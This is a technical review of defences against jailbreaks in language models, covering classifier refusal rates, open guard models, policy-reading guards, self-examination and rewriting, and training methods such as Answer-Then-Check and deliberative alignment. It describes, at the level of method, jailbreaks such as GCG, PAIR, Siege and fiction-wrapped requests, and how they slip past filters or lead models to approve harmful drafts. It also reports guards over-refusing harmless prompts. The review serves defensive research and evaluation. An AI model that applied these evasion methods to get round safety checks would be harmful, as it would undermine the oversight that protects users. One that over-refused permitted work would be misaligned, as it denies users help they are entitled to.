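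In the 2026 paper's own comparison, refusals of harmless queries fell by about 32%, from 0.073% with the last-generation system to 0.050% with the final one. Anthropic's announcement reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, where it was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The final system refused more than either of the two systems between it and the last-generation one. Its main improvement over those two is that it uses less compute, and it also resists attack somewhat better.

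None of these comparisons is exact. The 2025 system with the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 systems also cover biological, radiological and nuclear ones. With similarly broad rules, an improved version of the 2025 classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the prototype that outside attackers tested had refused about 44%, so progress has been greater than the comparison with 0.38% implies. The four systems in the table also protected different models, and their refusal rates come from the first week after each was deployed, so small differences between them mean little. The paper's 0.05% counts every refused query, including real attacks, so the rate for harmless queries should be slightly lower.

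An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% they blocked in general traffic. Larger classifiers usually flagged fewer harmless requests at the same level of robustness. Anyone building a service for chemists should measure the refusal rate on chemists' questions.

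### Open guard models

A company without Anthropic's resources can download a ready-made classifier, usually called a guard model. Meta released the first Llama Guard, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, in 2023. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that compares guard models, lists only 13,997 training examples for that model. Llama Guard 4 followed in 2025 with 12 billion parameters, but newer guards from other developers do considerably better.

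According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, covers 119 languages and was trained on 1.19 million examples. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Users can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the team trained strict and lenient versions of the classifier on one half of the data and had them label the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The team labeled an example controversial if the two versions disagreed on it.

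Developers usually report F1 scores for guard models:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The table gives averages over seven English benchmarks for prompts and seven for answers. WildGuard and PolyGuard are other open guards.

| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
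|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each benchmark | 90.0 | 83.9 |

Qwen Team's averages in the bottom row use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, but a deployed guard has to use one mode for a given service. With the mode fixed, Qwen3Guard is slightly worse than PolyGuard on prompts but still clearly the best on answers. The choice of mode matters more for prompts because some benchmarks count a borderline prompt as harmful, while others allow it on the assumption that the model will answer safely. On ToxicChat, the 8B model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, so a builder should choose the mode using examples from the actual service.

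Later tests also favour Qwen3Guard over Llama Guard. In *RealGuard* (2026), the smallest Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 79.2 on harmful answers, against 65.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 64.4 for Llama Guard 4. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen open guards and ranked every size of Qwen3Guard above both Llama Guard versions. Each paper introduces a rival guard, so there was no reason to favour Qwen3Guard.

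A guard with a high F1 score can still flag too many harmless requests to be used for blocking. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 90. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests among a million, the same guard catches 900 of them and flags 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. F1 scores therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's refusal rates, and a builder has to measure false positives on ordinary traffic separately.

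To stop the guard from reacting to irrelevant words, Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. This teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but it could still tell the two prompts apart by subject, which is how the probes in Schwarz's tests went wrong. Anthropic's harmless chemistry examples address this problem more directly.

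Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which scores each token as it arrives. The standard version has to reread the answer at each check. If it checks every 32 tokens, an answer of 640 tokens requires 20 checks and 6,720 tokens of reading, while the streaming version reads 640. To train the streaming version, the team had to find where each harmful answer first becomes harmful. They cut the answer off after each token, had several models continue it, and looked for the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A language model also had to judge the text up to that point as unsafe without any continuation. Otherwise, a harmless opening could be labeled harmful just because models often continue it with unsafe text.

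The streaming version scores about two points lower on average. In tests on final answers, its first flag was in the sentence marked by human annotators about 86% of the time. Answers that included chains of thought were harder, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

### Reading the policy at run time

Anthropic's classifiers and Qwen3Guard both learn a policy from labelled examples, so if the policy changes substantially, the builder has to make new examples and retrain. A guard model can instead read the policy together with the text it judges. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that work this way. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule against discussing cheats and apply it immediately, without first collecting thousands of posts. Developers can also share policies as text. OpenAI's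 *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of teen-safety policies written as prompts for these models.

The models write a chain of thought before their verdict, which helps a developer find unclear rules. But the chain of thought is not a reliable record of how they applied the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

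In OpenAI's internal test, the models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. The models' average accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a guard that got each verdict right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time.

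On public benchmarks, the advantage over a trained classifier is small or absent. The larger model has an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3 on ToxicChat, while Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode scores 81.3 and 82.8. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. However, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that the smaller model did better than Llama Guard under jailbreak attacks. Both used the same 14 categories of harm, so the improvement must come from the model or its reasoning.

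The main disadvantages are compute and delay. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and needs a high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. In some launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology, it runs Safety Reasoner only on content that small classifiers mark as relevant. This is also a cascade, but the first stage checks for a subject, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in parallel with the service and intervenes afterwards if necessary, which avoids a delay but may let the user see some of the harmful text.

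Shorter reasoning reduces the delay. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards that don't reason took an average of 0.019 seconds. Unrestricted reasoning added 171% to this time, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 35%. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with ten "latent tokens", lists of numbers the model computes instead of words. Its guard ran about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of similar size and averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests with changing policies. But developers can't read latent tokens, so the guard's only readable explanation is the list of violated rules it gives with its verdict.

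A guard that accepts any policy won't necessarily apply it well. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guards on policies of 1 to 100 rules for judging the behaviour of AI agents. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test but 71.8% on the DynaBench benchmark. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policy text to a small guard's training data raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but barely changed its results on two others.

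For a new or changing policy, it is better to start with a guard model that reads the rules at run time, since the builder can correct a rule in minutes. Once the policy is stable and traffic is high, a trained classifier will usually be cheaper and at least as accurate. The builder can use the slower guard model to label training examples for the classifier, but should have people check a sample of the labels, because the classifier will learn the guard's mistakes.

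## Having the model examine and revise its answer

A company that doesn't want to run a separate guard model can call its main model a second time to check whether the draft answer is harmful, or to rewrite it. Neither step needs training data or access to the weights. Rewriting could also give someone with a borderline request a safe answer instead of a refusal. There is good evidence that checking the draft stops many jailbreaks. Rewriting makes a model with no other defence much safer, but tests don't show that it adds any safety once good checks are running.

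### From training data to run-time rewriting

Critique and revision began as a way of producing training data. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It criticised each answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrote it. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model answered in a single pass, so users didn't have to wait for a revision.

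A reward model rated the answers as more harmless but less helpful after each rewrite. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Large models' rewrites were about as harmless when the researchers asked for them directly, without first having the model criticize its answer. Many of the criticisms were also inaccurate or exaggerated. A builder who rewrites answers at run time could therefore try skipping the criticism, which would save a call to the model.

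In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) had models check answers at run time without revising them. They put the answer alone into a new prompt and asked whether it contained harmful content, so the judging model never saw the jailbreak. They tested this on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Both models recognised up to 98% of their own harmful answers, but Llama 2 also flagged 42% of its own harmless answers when the question about harm came before the answer, and 9% when it came after. GPT-3.5 flagged no harmless answers with either order. The researchers had picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, so the test is weak evidence about subtler harm.

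In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) also had the model revise its answers at run time. A separate scoring model rated each draft for harm. If the draft was harmful, the main model had to explain what was wrong and then write a new answer. One round cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2% on Starling 7B and from 80% to 5% on Zephyr 7B, two open-weight models with little safety training. Further rounds helped until about the fourth.

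The same scoring model selected which drafts to rewrite and judged which attacks had succeeded, so refusing every flagged draft would have given an attack success rate of exactly 0%. The remaining 2% to 5% comes from rewriting those drafts instead of refusing. The test also doesn't show that a model can detect its own harmful answers, because the scoring model flagged them.

In most of the failures, the criticism was correct but the rewrite was still harmful. The jailbreak prompt was still in the model's input during the rewrite, and the model followed its instructions again. Kim and colleagues then put the prompt and the draft into a data format, so that the model was less likely to treat them as instructions. This reduced the attack success rate after one round of revision to 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr.

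### SafeBehavior step by step

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, combine a check on the prompt, a check on the draft and a rewrite. One model does all the work:

1. It summarises the intent of the request. If the intent is clearly harmful, the system refuses at once. Otherwise, the model labels the request "safe" or "borderline" and lists its purpose and any risky elements.
2. It writes a draft answer.
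3. It analyses the draft, listing risks, evidence and possible effects. It then compares this analysis with the summary of the intent and gives a score S from 0 (safe) to 1 (severe violation).
4. The system returns the draft if S is below 0.3 and refuses if S is above 0.7.
5. If S is in between, the model rewrites the draft. The rewriting prompt contains the content policy, the user's request, the draft and the list of risks, and it gives safety priority over what the user wanted.

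The two thresholds come from one setting, τ = 0.3, with refusal for scores above 1 − τ, or 0.7. The scoring prompt allows only five scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so only a score of 0.5 leads to a rewrite. Every value of τ above 0.25 and up to 0.5 produces the same decisions, which may be one reason the researchers found that changing τ made little difference.

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a woman discovers that her ex-husband has been tracking her phone. The model labels the request "borderline", gives its purpose as fiction and lists "tracking without consent" as a risky element. In the draft, the ex-husband boasts about how he installed the app and hid it. The analysis identifies this passage as a risk, and the draft scores 0.5. The novelist receives a rewritten scene that keeps the discovery and the argument but leaves out the method. She would have received the unrevised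 draft if it had scored 0.25, or a refusal if it had scored 0.75.

The paper's example of a rewrite is less encouraging than the system's intended behaviour. The prompt, which Zhao and colleagues class as an attack, sets up a dystopian story about an app that secretly tracks people. In the rewrite, the characters discuss consent, data minimisation and third-party audits. The result is safe, but few novelists would want to use it. In another example, the system gave a draft about a hacker the maximum score and refused. It listed as evidence that a notorious hacker was preparing an operation and wanted to expose a surveillance regime's secrets, but a lot of harmless science fiction has a similar plot.

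### Tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B

Zhao and colleagues compared SafeBehavior with seven other defences, three of which also rely on prompting the main model. Self-Reminder adds instructions to answer responsibly. Intention Analysis has the model identify the purpose of the request before it answers. Self-Examination is the method from Phute and colleagues.

The five attacks were GCG, which adds gibberish to the request, and four that use more readable text. Papillon and DeepInception hide the request in a scenario, IFSJ surrounds it with examples of compliance, and PPPI disguises it as a policy file. To measure the false positive rate, the researchers had GPT-3 write 150 borderline requests that comply with OpenAI's safety policy. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5 7B, then Mistral 7B.

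| Defence | GCG | Papillon | IFSJ | DeepInception | PPPI | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 64% | 34% / 24% | 50% / 74% | 74% / 16% | 84% / 62% | 0% / 0% |
| Self-Reminder | 4% / 4% | 8% / 22% | 32% / 54% | 2% / 4% | 76% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| Intention Analysis | 2% / 2% | 0% / 14% | 6% / 4% | 0% / 4% | 22% / 18% | 0% / 4% |
| Self-Examination | 0% / 0% | 8% / 28% | 16% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 2% / 0% |
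| SafeBehavior | 0% / 0% | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

SafeBehavior is the most robust defense, cutting the average attack success rate from 57% to 1.0% on Qwen and from 48% to 1.6% on Mistral. Self-Examination achieves most of this reduction with one extra question to the model, lowering the average to 5% on Qwen and 14% on Mistral. Self-Reminder left it at 24% on both models, mainly because it did little against the IFSJ and PPPI attacks. Kim and colleagues also found Self-Reminder weak, with attack success rates of 49% on Starling and 64% on Zephyr.

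Small differences in the table mean little, because each test seems to have used only about 50 prompts (nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%). For example, Self-Examination appears to make Mistral slightly more vulnerable to Papillon, probably by chance. Even a rate of zero across all 150 harmless requests is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 2%, which is 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system.

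The largest advantage came in a test with Siege, an attack in which another model reads each reply and writes a stronger follow-up:

| Defence | Attack success after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 56% | 72% |
| Intention Analysis | 58% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 72% | 86% |
| Self-Examination | 74% | 96% |
| SafeBehavior | 12% | 14% |

Self-Examination did much worse against Siege than in the single-turn tests, possibly because each reply looks fairly harmless when the model judges it without the rest of the conversation. SafeBehavior also considers the user's intent, which may explain why it did better, but one attack in seven still succeeded. Zhao and colleagues don't name the model they used or give a result without a defence, so it is unclear how much SafeBehavior reduced the risk. They also didn't test its stages separately against Siege.

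### What the rewrite adds

Zhao and colleagues did test the stages separately (an ablation) for the single-turn attacks. The last column shows the full system's results for Qwen and Mistral from the main test.

| Attack | Intent check | Draft check | Rewrite | Both checks | Intent check and rewrite | Draft check and rewrite | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
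| Papillon | 5% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 5% / 8% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PPPI | 20% | 6% | 18% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| IFSJ | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Average | 5.8% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% / 1.6% |

The paper doesn't specify which model the ablation used. The results fit Qwen better than Mistral, because rewriting alone let through 20% of DeepInception attacks, while Mistral with no defence let through only 16%. Whichever model it was, rewriting alone stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so a developer with no other defence would benefit a lot from it.

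Rewriting looks much less useful alongside the other stages. It halved the average attack success rate when only the intent check was running, since nothing else was examining the draft, but adding it to the draft check made almost no difference. With both checks and no rewrite, the average was already 0.2%, leaving little to improve. The full system let through 5% or 8% of Papillon attacks, compared with 1% for the two checks alone. These numbers are too small to show that adding rewriting to both checks made the system less safe, but they give no evidence that it helped.

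Rewriting could plausibly do harm, because the rewriting prompt includes the user's original request, including the jailbreak, and Kim and colleagues found that models often obey the jailbreak at this point. Their system scored each rewrite and tried again if it was still harmful, whereas SafeBehavior returns the rewrite without checking it. Scoring the rewrite would be a simple fix, though it would require more model calls.

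Zhao and colleagues' main argument for rewriting, however, is that it avoids needless refusals, and their test couldn't show this. The undefended models flagged none of the harmless requests, and neither did the full system. They report only attack success for the ablation, so we don't know whether the two checks without the rewrite would have refused any harmless requests. If not, the rewrite prevented no needless refusals. The false positive rate also presumably ignores needless rewrites, so an answer could lose most of its value without counting as a mistake.

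A better test would need harmless requests that often produce a draft score of 0.5. The builder could run three versions of the system, one that returns those drafts, one that refuses and one that rewrites them, and measure attack success and how useful people find the answers. Rewriting is worthwhile if its answers are clearly more useful than refusals and nearly as safe. The builder should also count how many real requests produce drafts that score 0.5, because rewriting can't matter much if almost none do.

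### Can a deceived model judge its own answer?

The main objection to self-examination is that a jailbreak prompt that gets a model to write a harmful answer may also get it to approve that answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports that self-correction gets worse when the model reviewing the answer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it, especially in smaller models. Reviewing a draft also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. If it has not learned that a chemical is a weapons precursor, it will probably miss the danger in the draft too.

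Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-revision in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after suppressing their refusal direction. They gave the models 90 harmful prompts and asked them to criticise and rewrite their answers. Rewriting greatly reduced the harm in the two Llama-based models' answers, although Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but only added warnings, leaving the harmful content in place. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 7B often failed to identify any problem, and some criticisms suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

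Qwen could still classify harmful situations fairly well in a multiple-choice test, so it had not lost all its knowledge of harm. A structured question may work better than an open request for criticism, and SafeBehavior partly takes this approach by using fixed scores. But the experiment damaged the models used as judges, while a jailbreak changes only the prompt, so the results reflect a worse situation than most builders face.

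The reply to the objection rests on this difference. A jailbreak works through the text of the prompt, so a new call that contains only the draft removes most of the deception. Harm is also usually easier to recognise in a draft that lists working instructions than in a request hidden in five layers of fiction. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, likewise argue that models are better at spotting violations of written principles than at avoiding them. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that self-evaluation stayed accurate on attack prompts that defeated Llama Guard and commercial moderation services, although attacks on self-evaluation also exist.

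Judging the draft answer can also reduce over-refusal. According to *Safe responses matter* (2026), a study of models that accept both images and text, guards that read only the input refuse too much because many alarming questions get safe answers, and these guards don't check the answer.

The reply is convincing for openly harmful answers but weaker for answers in code words and for harm spread over several turns. A builder has to choose between showing the judge the prompt, which may mislead it, and hiding the prompt, which may leave it without the context it needs. As a compromise, SafeBehavior's scoring step uses summaries of the request and the draft, which reduces the influence of the jailbreak's instructions if the model's summaries are accurate.

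The critic can also be a different model. *RedDebate* (2025) found that feedback from several models, combined with a memory of earlier mistakes, worked better than self-critique. This helps with shared blind spots but requires more than one model. *REFLECTOR* (2026) argues more broadly that a model can ignore run-time instructions or follow them only superficially, and instead trains the model to check its work.

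### Newer comparisons of rewriting and blocking

The clearest comparison from 2026 is *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), which tested agents that use software tools, with 400 scenarios on each of four models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, a checker examined each proposed action and could block it. In another, the agent could also revise its plan after a block.

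| System | Unsafe actions carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| Check before acting | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Check and plan revision | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The improvement from 7.7% to 7.1% could easily be chance (p = 0.614), and on GPT-5.3 the rate of unsafe actions rose slightly. False positives fell slightly, from 2.2% to 1.7%, the kind of benefit Zhao and colleagues claim for rewriting. Verma and colleagues built the system, so they had no reason to understate the value of revision. Their result therefore supports the SafeBehavior ablation, although the scenarios were not mainly jailbreaks.

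They also compared ways of repairing 426 written answers that had scored poorly on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Trying again up to three times without feedback brought 49% of the answers up to standard. When the original model received feedback and rewrote its answer, 60% passed, with no significant difference in usefulness. A separate safety-tuned model got 97% to pass, but its rewrites were 22% less useful than the originals. Twenty-one rewrites by the original models made the answer worse.

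Few of these answers were dangerous, so the results are better evidence about answer quality than about jailbreaks. They suggest that developers should compare rewriting with a plain second attempt as well as with a refusal. On the five qualities that repair improved, a plain second attempt succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 87% for rewriting with feedback.

Bell and colleagues found more benefit from revision. Their system puts a list of principles in the prompt, has the model rate its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, and asks for a rewrite only if a rating is below 3. This threshold avoids needless revision, which uses extra computation and can spoil a good answer. Compared with only putting the principles in the prompt, adding the rating and rewriting steps improved compliance and especially reduced rare but serious violations. Because the comparison tests both steps together,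 it doesn't show whether rewriting low-rated drafts is safer than replacing them with refusals.

### Extra calls and waiting time

SafeBehavior's published prompts suggest that, for a harmless request, it calls the model four times if it returns the draft and five times if it rewrites it. If the model generates 50 tokens per second and writes 100 tokens for the intent summary, 600 for the draft, 150 for the analysis and one for the score, the user waits about 17 seconds before seeing anything. Without the defence, the first words would appear almost at once and the whole answer would take 12 seconds. A rewrite as long as the draft would bring the total to 29 seconds. Writing the draft during the intent check would save only two seconds.

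Zhao and colleagues describe SafeBehavior as efficient, and it was the fastest of the defences they timed against GCG and DeepInception because it refused most of those prompts at the first stage. A harmless request has to pass through every check, and nearly all the traffic on a public service is harmless. The time taken on harmless requests therefore matters much more than the time taken on attacks, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

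Several methods reduce the computation that checking and revision require. Phute and colleagues' check needs only one extra call and a one-line verdict. Bell and colleagues skip the rewrite for drafts that score well, and report using between a fifth and a half as many tokens as simpler adaptations of self-correction. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) has the model pause at intervals while it writes and judge the text so far. If the text is harmful, the model goes back and writes a safer continuation. This avoids finishing a long harmful draft, but a service that streams answers must still hold back each stretch of text until the model has checked it.

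A builder could also make self-examination the second stage of a cascade, so that only a few percent of users have the long wait.

### Putting a warning before the prompt

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check before the main model answers. A separate model analyses the prompt and writes a short risk report. If the prompt is clearly unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise, it places the report before the user's prompt, and the main model answers. Because a different model does the analysis, the two are less likely to miss the same problems. The answer can also stream as usual once the report is ready. The disadvantage is that nothing checks the answer, so the defence misses harm that appears only there.

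Xu and colleagues tested a quick version and a thorough one. In the quick version, a small Qwen3Guard model writes a fixed-format report of about 28 tokens. In the thorough version, a larger model investigates the prompt with several tools, such as a pattern detector and a harm classifier. Its reports average about 190 or 300 tokens, depending on the model, not counting the tokens used in the investigation.

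Against an attack that uses citations to sound authoritative, the quick version cut the success rate on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 75% to 14%, and the thorough version cut it to 3%. Multi-turn stories were harder to stop. On Qwen3-Thinking, the quick version cut their success rate from 100% to 69%, and the thorough version cut it to about 50%. But Xu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal or a safe redirection as a success. A judge rated the remaining answers much lower for harm, with averages of 1.0 to 1.4 on a scale where 1 is a refusal or safe redirection and 5 is full compliance, so many of the attacks counted as successes produced little of use to the attacker.

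A wrong report can mislead the main model. In one case, a user asked about methods of identity theft for a supposed educational project. The quick version labelled the prompt safe, and the main model's reply praised the project and offered to help improve it. The thorough version labelled the request suspicious, and the main model's reply was more cautious. A builder could leave out the report when the verdict is "safe", so that the main model isn't told a missed attack is safe.

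Xu and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so it is unclear how often the warnings make a model refuse them. They also didn't test blocking unsafe prompts without adding a warning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the warning and how much from the blocking.

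## Training the model to check its answer before giving it

Self-examination needs extra calls because a model doesn't normally check its answer unless someone asks. Developers can instead train the model to check its answer within a single response. This takes training data and access to the weights, but no second prompt or guard model. The model learns how to check its answer as well as which requests to decline.

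### Answer-Then-Check

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* proposes a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarises the answer it would give, then checks whether the summary breaks a safety policy, and finally writes either the full answer or a refusal. The user sees only the final part. As with SafeBehavior, the idea is that a jailbreak can hide what the user is asking for, but a plan for the answer usually reveals it. The summary is one to five sentences long, so it takes much less time to write than a full draft.

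In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to kill the lights in a room. The trained model lists wall switches, dimmers and phone apps in its summary, finds nothing harmful in its analysis, and answers. A model trained with STAIR, an earlier method for teaching models to reason about safety, refuses because "kill the lights" might mean damaging them.

The researchers built 80,426 training examples. Most models refuse to plan harmful answers, so an uncensored model answered the harmful prompts and an ordinary model answered the harmless ones. The researchers then used Llama Guard 3 to remove safe answers from the harmful set and unsafe answers from the harmless set. Other models wrote the summaries and analyses, and a final filter removed self-contradictory analyses.

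Harmless prompts make up 56% of the data, and most of them are questions written in the style of a jailbreak. In one, an intergalactic negotiator who fears the passing of time asks how to shorten business meetings. These examples teach the model not to refuse a prompt just because it contains a strange story.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The first column reuses PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o mini. In the second, PAIR attacks the tested model directly. The average covers seven attacks and the plain requests. WildJailbreak is a conventional set of 262,000 safety examples.

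| Defence | Reused PAIR prompts | Direct PAIR | Average | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 64.9% | 73.8% | 49.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 as output filter | 53.7% | 49.2% | 21.9% | 6.4% |
| WildJailbreak training | 55.3% | 67.1% | 28.3% | 5.2% |
| STAIR | 31.6% | 57.8% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check, examples only | 10.2% | 30.4% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, with reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

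Answer-Then-Check has the lowest average attack success rate and the lowest over-refusal. Llama Guard supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning, so its ratings are biased in favour of the model in the bottom row, but that model's average is also below 2% with two other judges. The choice of judge matters more for the version trained only on examples, where direct PAIR succeeded 30% of the time when judged by Llama Guard and 10% when judged by another classifier. Training also lowered the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, from 61.9% to 59.8% with examples only and to 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

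The second row of the table shows that an output filter can miss most harmful answers. Llama Guard let through about five in six of the answers to reused PAIR prompts that it later classified as harmful. As a filter it read each answer with the jailbreak prompt, and as a judge it read the answer with the original plain request. The jailbreak prompt's disguise of the request was evidently enough to change the classification.

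Some of the improvement comes from the format itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 63,000 Answer-Then-Check examples based only on WildJailbreak prompts, and the average attack success rate was 24.5%, compared with 35.1% with the full conventional set. The new format did worse against one attack, GPTFuzzer, which mutates known jailbreak templates. By one judge, GPTFuzzer succeeded 25% of the time against the new format and 0.6% against the conventional training.

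### When the check passes a harmful summary

A jailbreak might also get the model to approve its own harmful plan. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports that this happened for 2.4% of prompts on average. The rate was 8.0% with reused PAIR prompts, 1.3% and 0.3% with two other attacks, and 0% with plain harmful requests. The average leaves out direct PAIR, which was harder to resist.

These percentages are shares of all prompts, so they understate how often the check fails when a summary is harmful. Another evaluator gave the summaries an average harm score of 0.22 out of 1 under the reused PAIR prompts. If that means about a fifth of the summaries were harmful, the check missed more than a third of them. For plain requests, the average harm score was higher, at 0.38, and the check missed no harmful summaries. The estimate for the PAIR prompts is very rough, but it suggests that the check is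 much weaker under attack.

The check also covers only the model's summary of its planned answer. Across the three attacks, 44 prompts drew harmful answers, but the check passed a harmful summary for only 30 of them. At least 14 attacks must have succeeded in some other way, perhaps because a harmless-sounding summary led to a harmful answer. An output filter could catch some of these answers.

The reinforcement learning version addresses the problem by making the summary safe too. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

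reward = 0.45 × (summary is safe) + 0.45 × (final answer is safe) + 0.1 × (format is correct)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. For harmless prompts close to the boundary, 0.45 of the reward depends on not refusing. The summaries' average safety score rose from 0.79 to above 0.99, so the model had mostly stopped planning harmful answers and the check had little left to catch. This makes the best version closer to ordinary refusal training than its name suggests. It also solves a practical problem, since the version trained only on examples writes harmful summaries that a provider has to hide, and anyone running the model themselves can read them.

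On a set of mathematics problems, the check increased Qwen's running time from 58 to 77 seconds. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without a check taught the model to skip it for ordinary questions, which cut the time to 62 seconds. On Llama, adding these examples raised the success rate of the reused PAIR prompts from 10% to 14%.

### Deliberative alignment

Answer-Then-Check has the model examine a planned answer. Deliberative alignment leaves the model freer to reason about the request, but teaches it the text of the safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training as follows:

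1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and collect its chains of thought and answers. A reward model that can read the rules filters out poor examples.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve the reasoning.

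A model trained with Constitutional AI never sees the written rules and has to infer them from examples. With deliberative alignment, the model can state a rule in its chain of thought and apply it to a case the examples didn't cover.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the text, identifies the attempt to get round the policy, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. Unlike Anthropic's input classifier, a model that can decode the text may be able to answer harmless requests in cipher.

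OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. That comparison can't show how much the rules contributed, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including being a reasoning model. OpenAI also used the method for o3 and later built safe-completion training on it.

Outside researchers have tested imitations of deliberative alignment on small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had larger reasoning models write the training examples for smaller student models. The PAIR attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B. The students also received extra safety data, which may explain part of the improvement.

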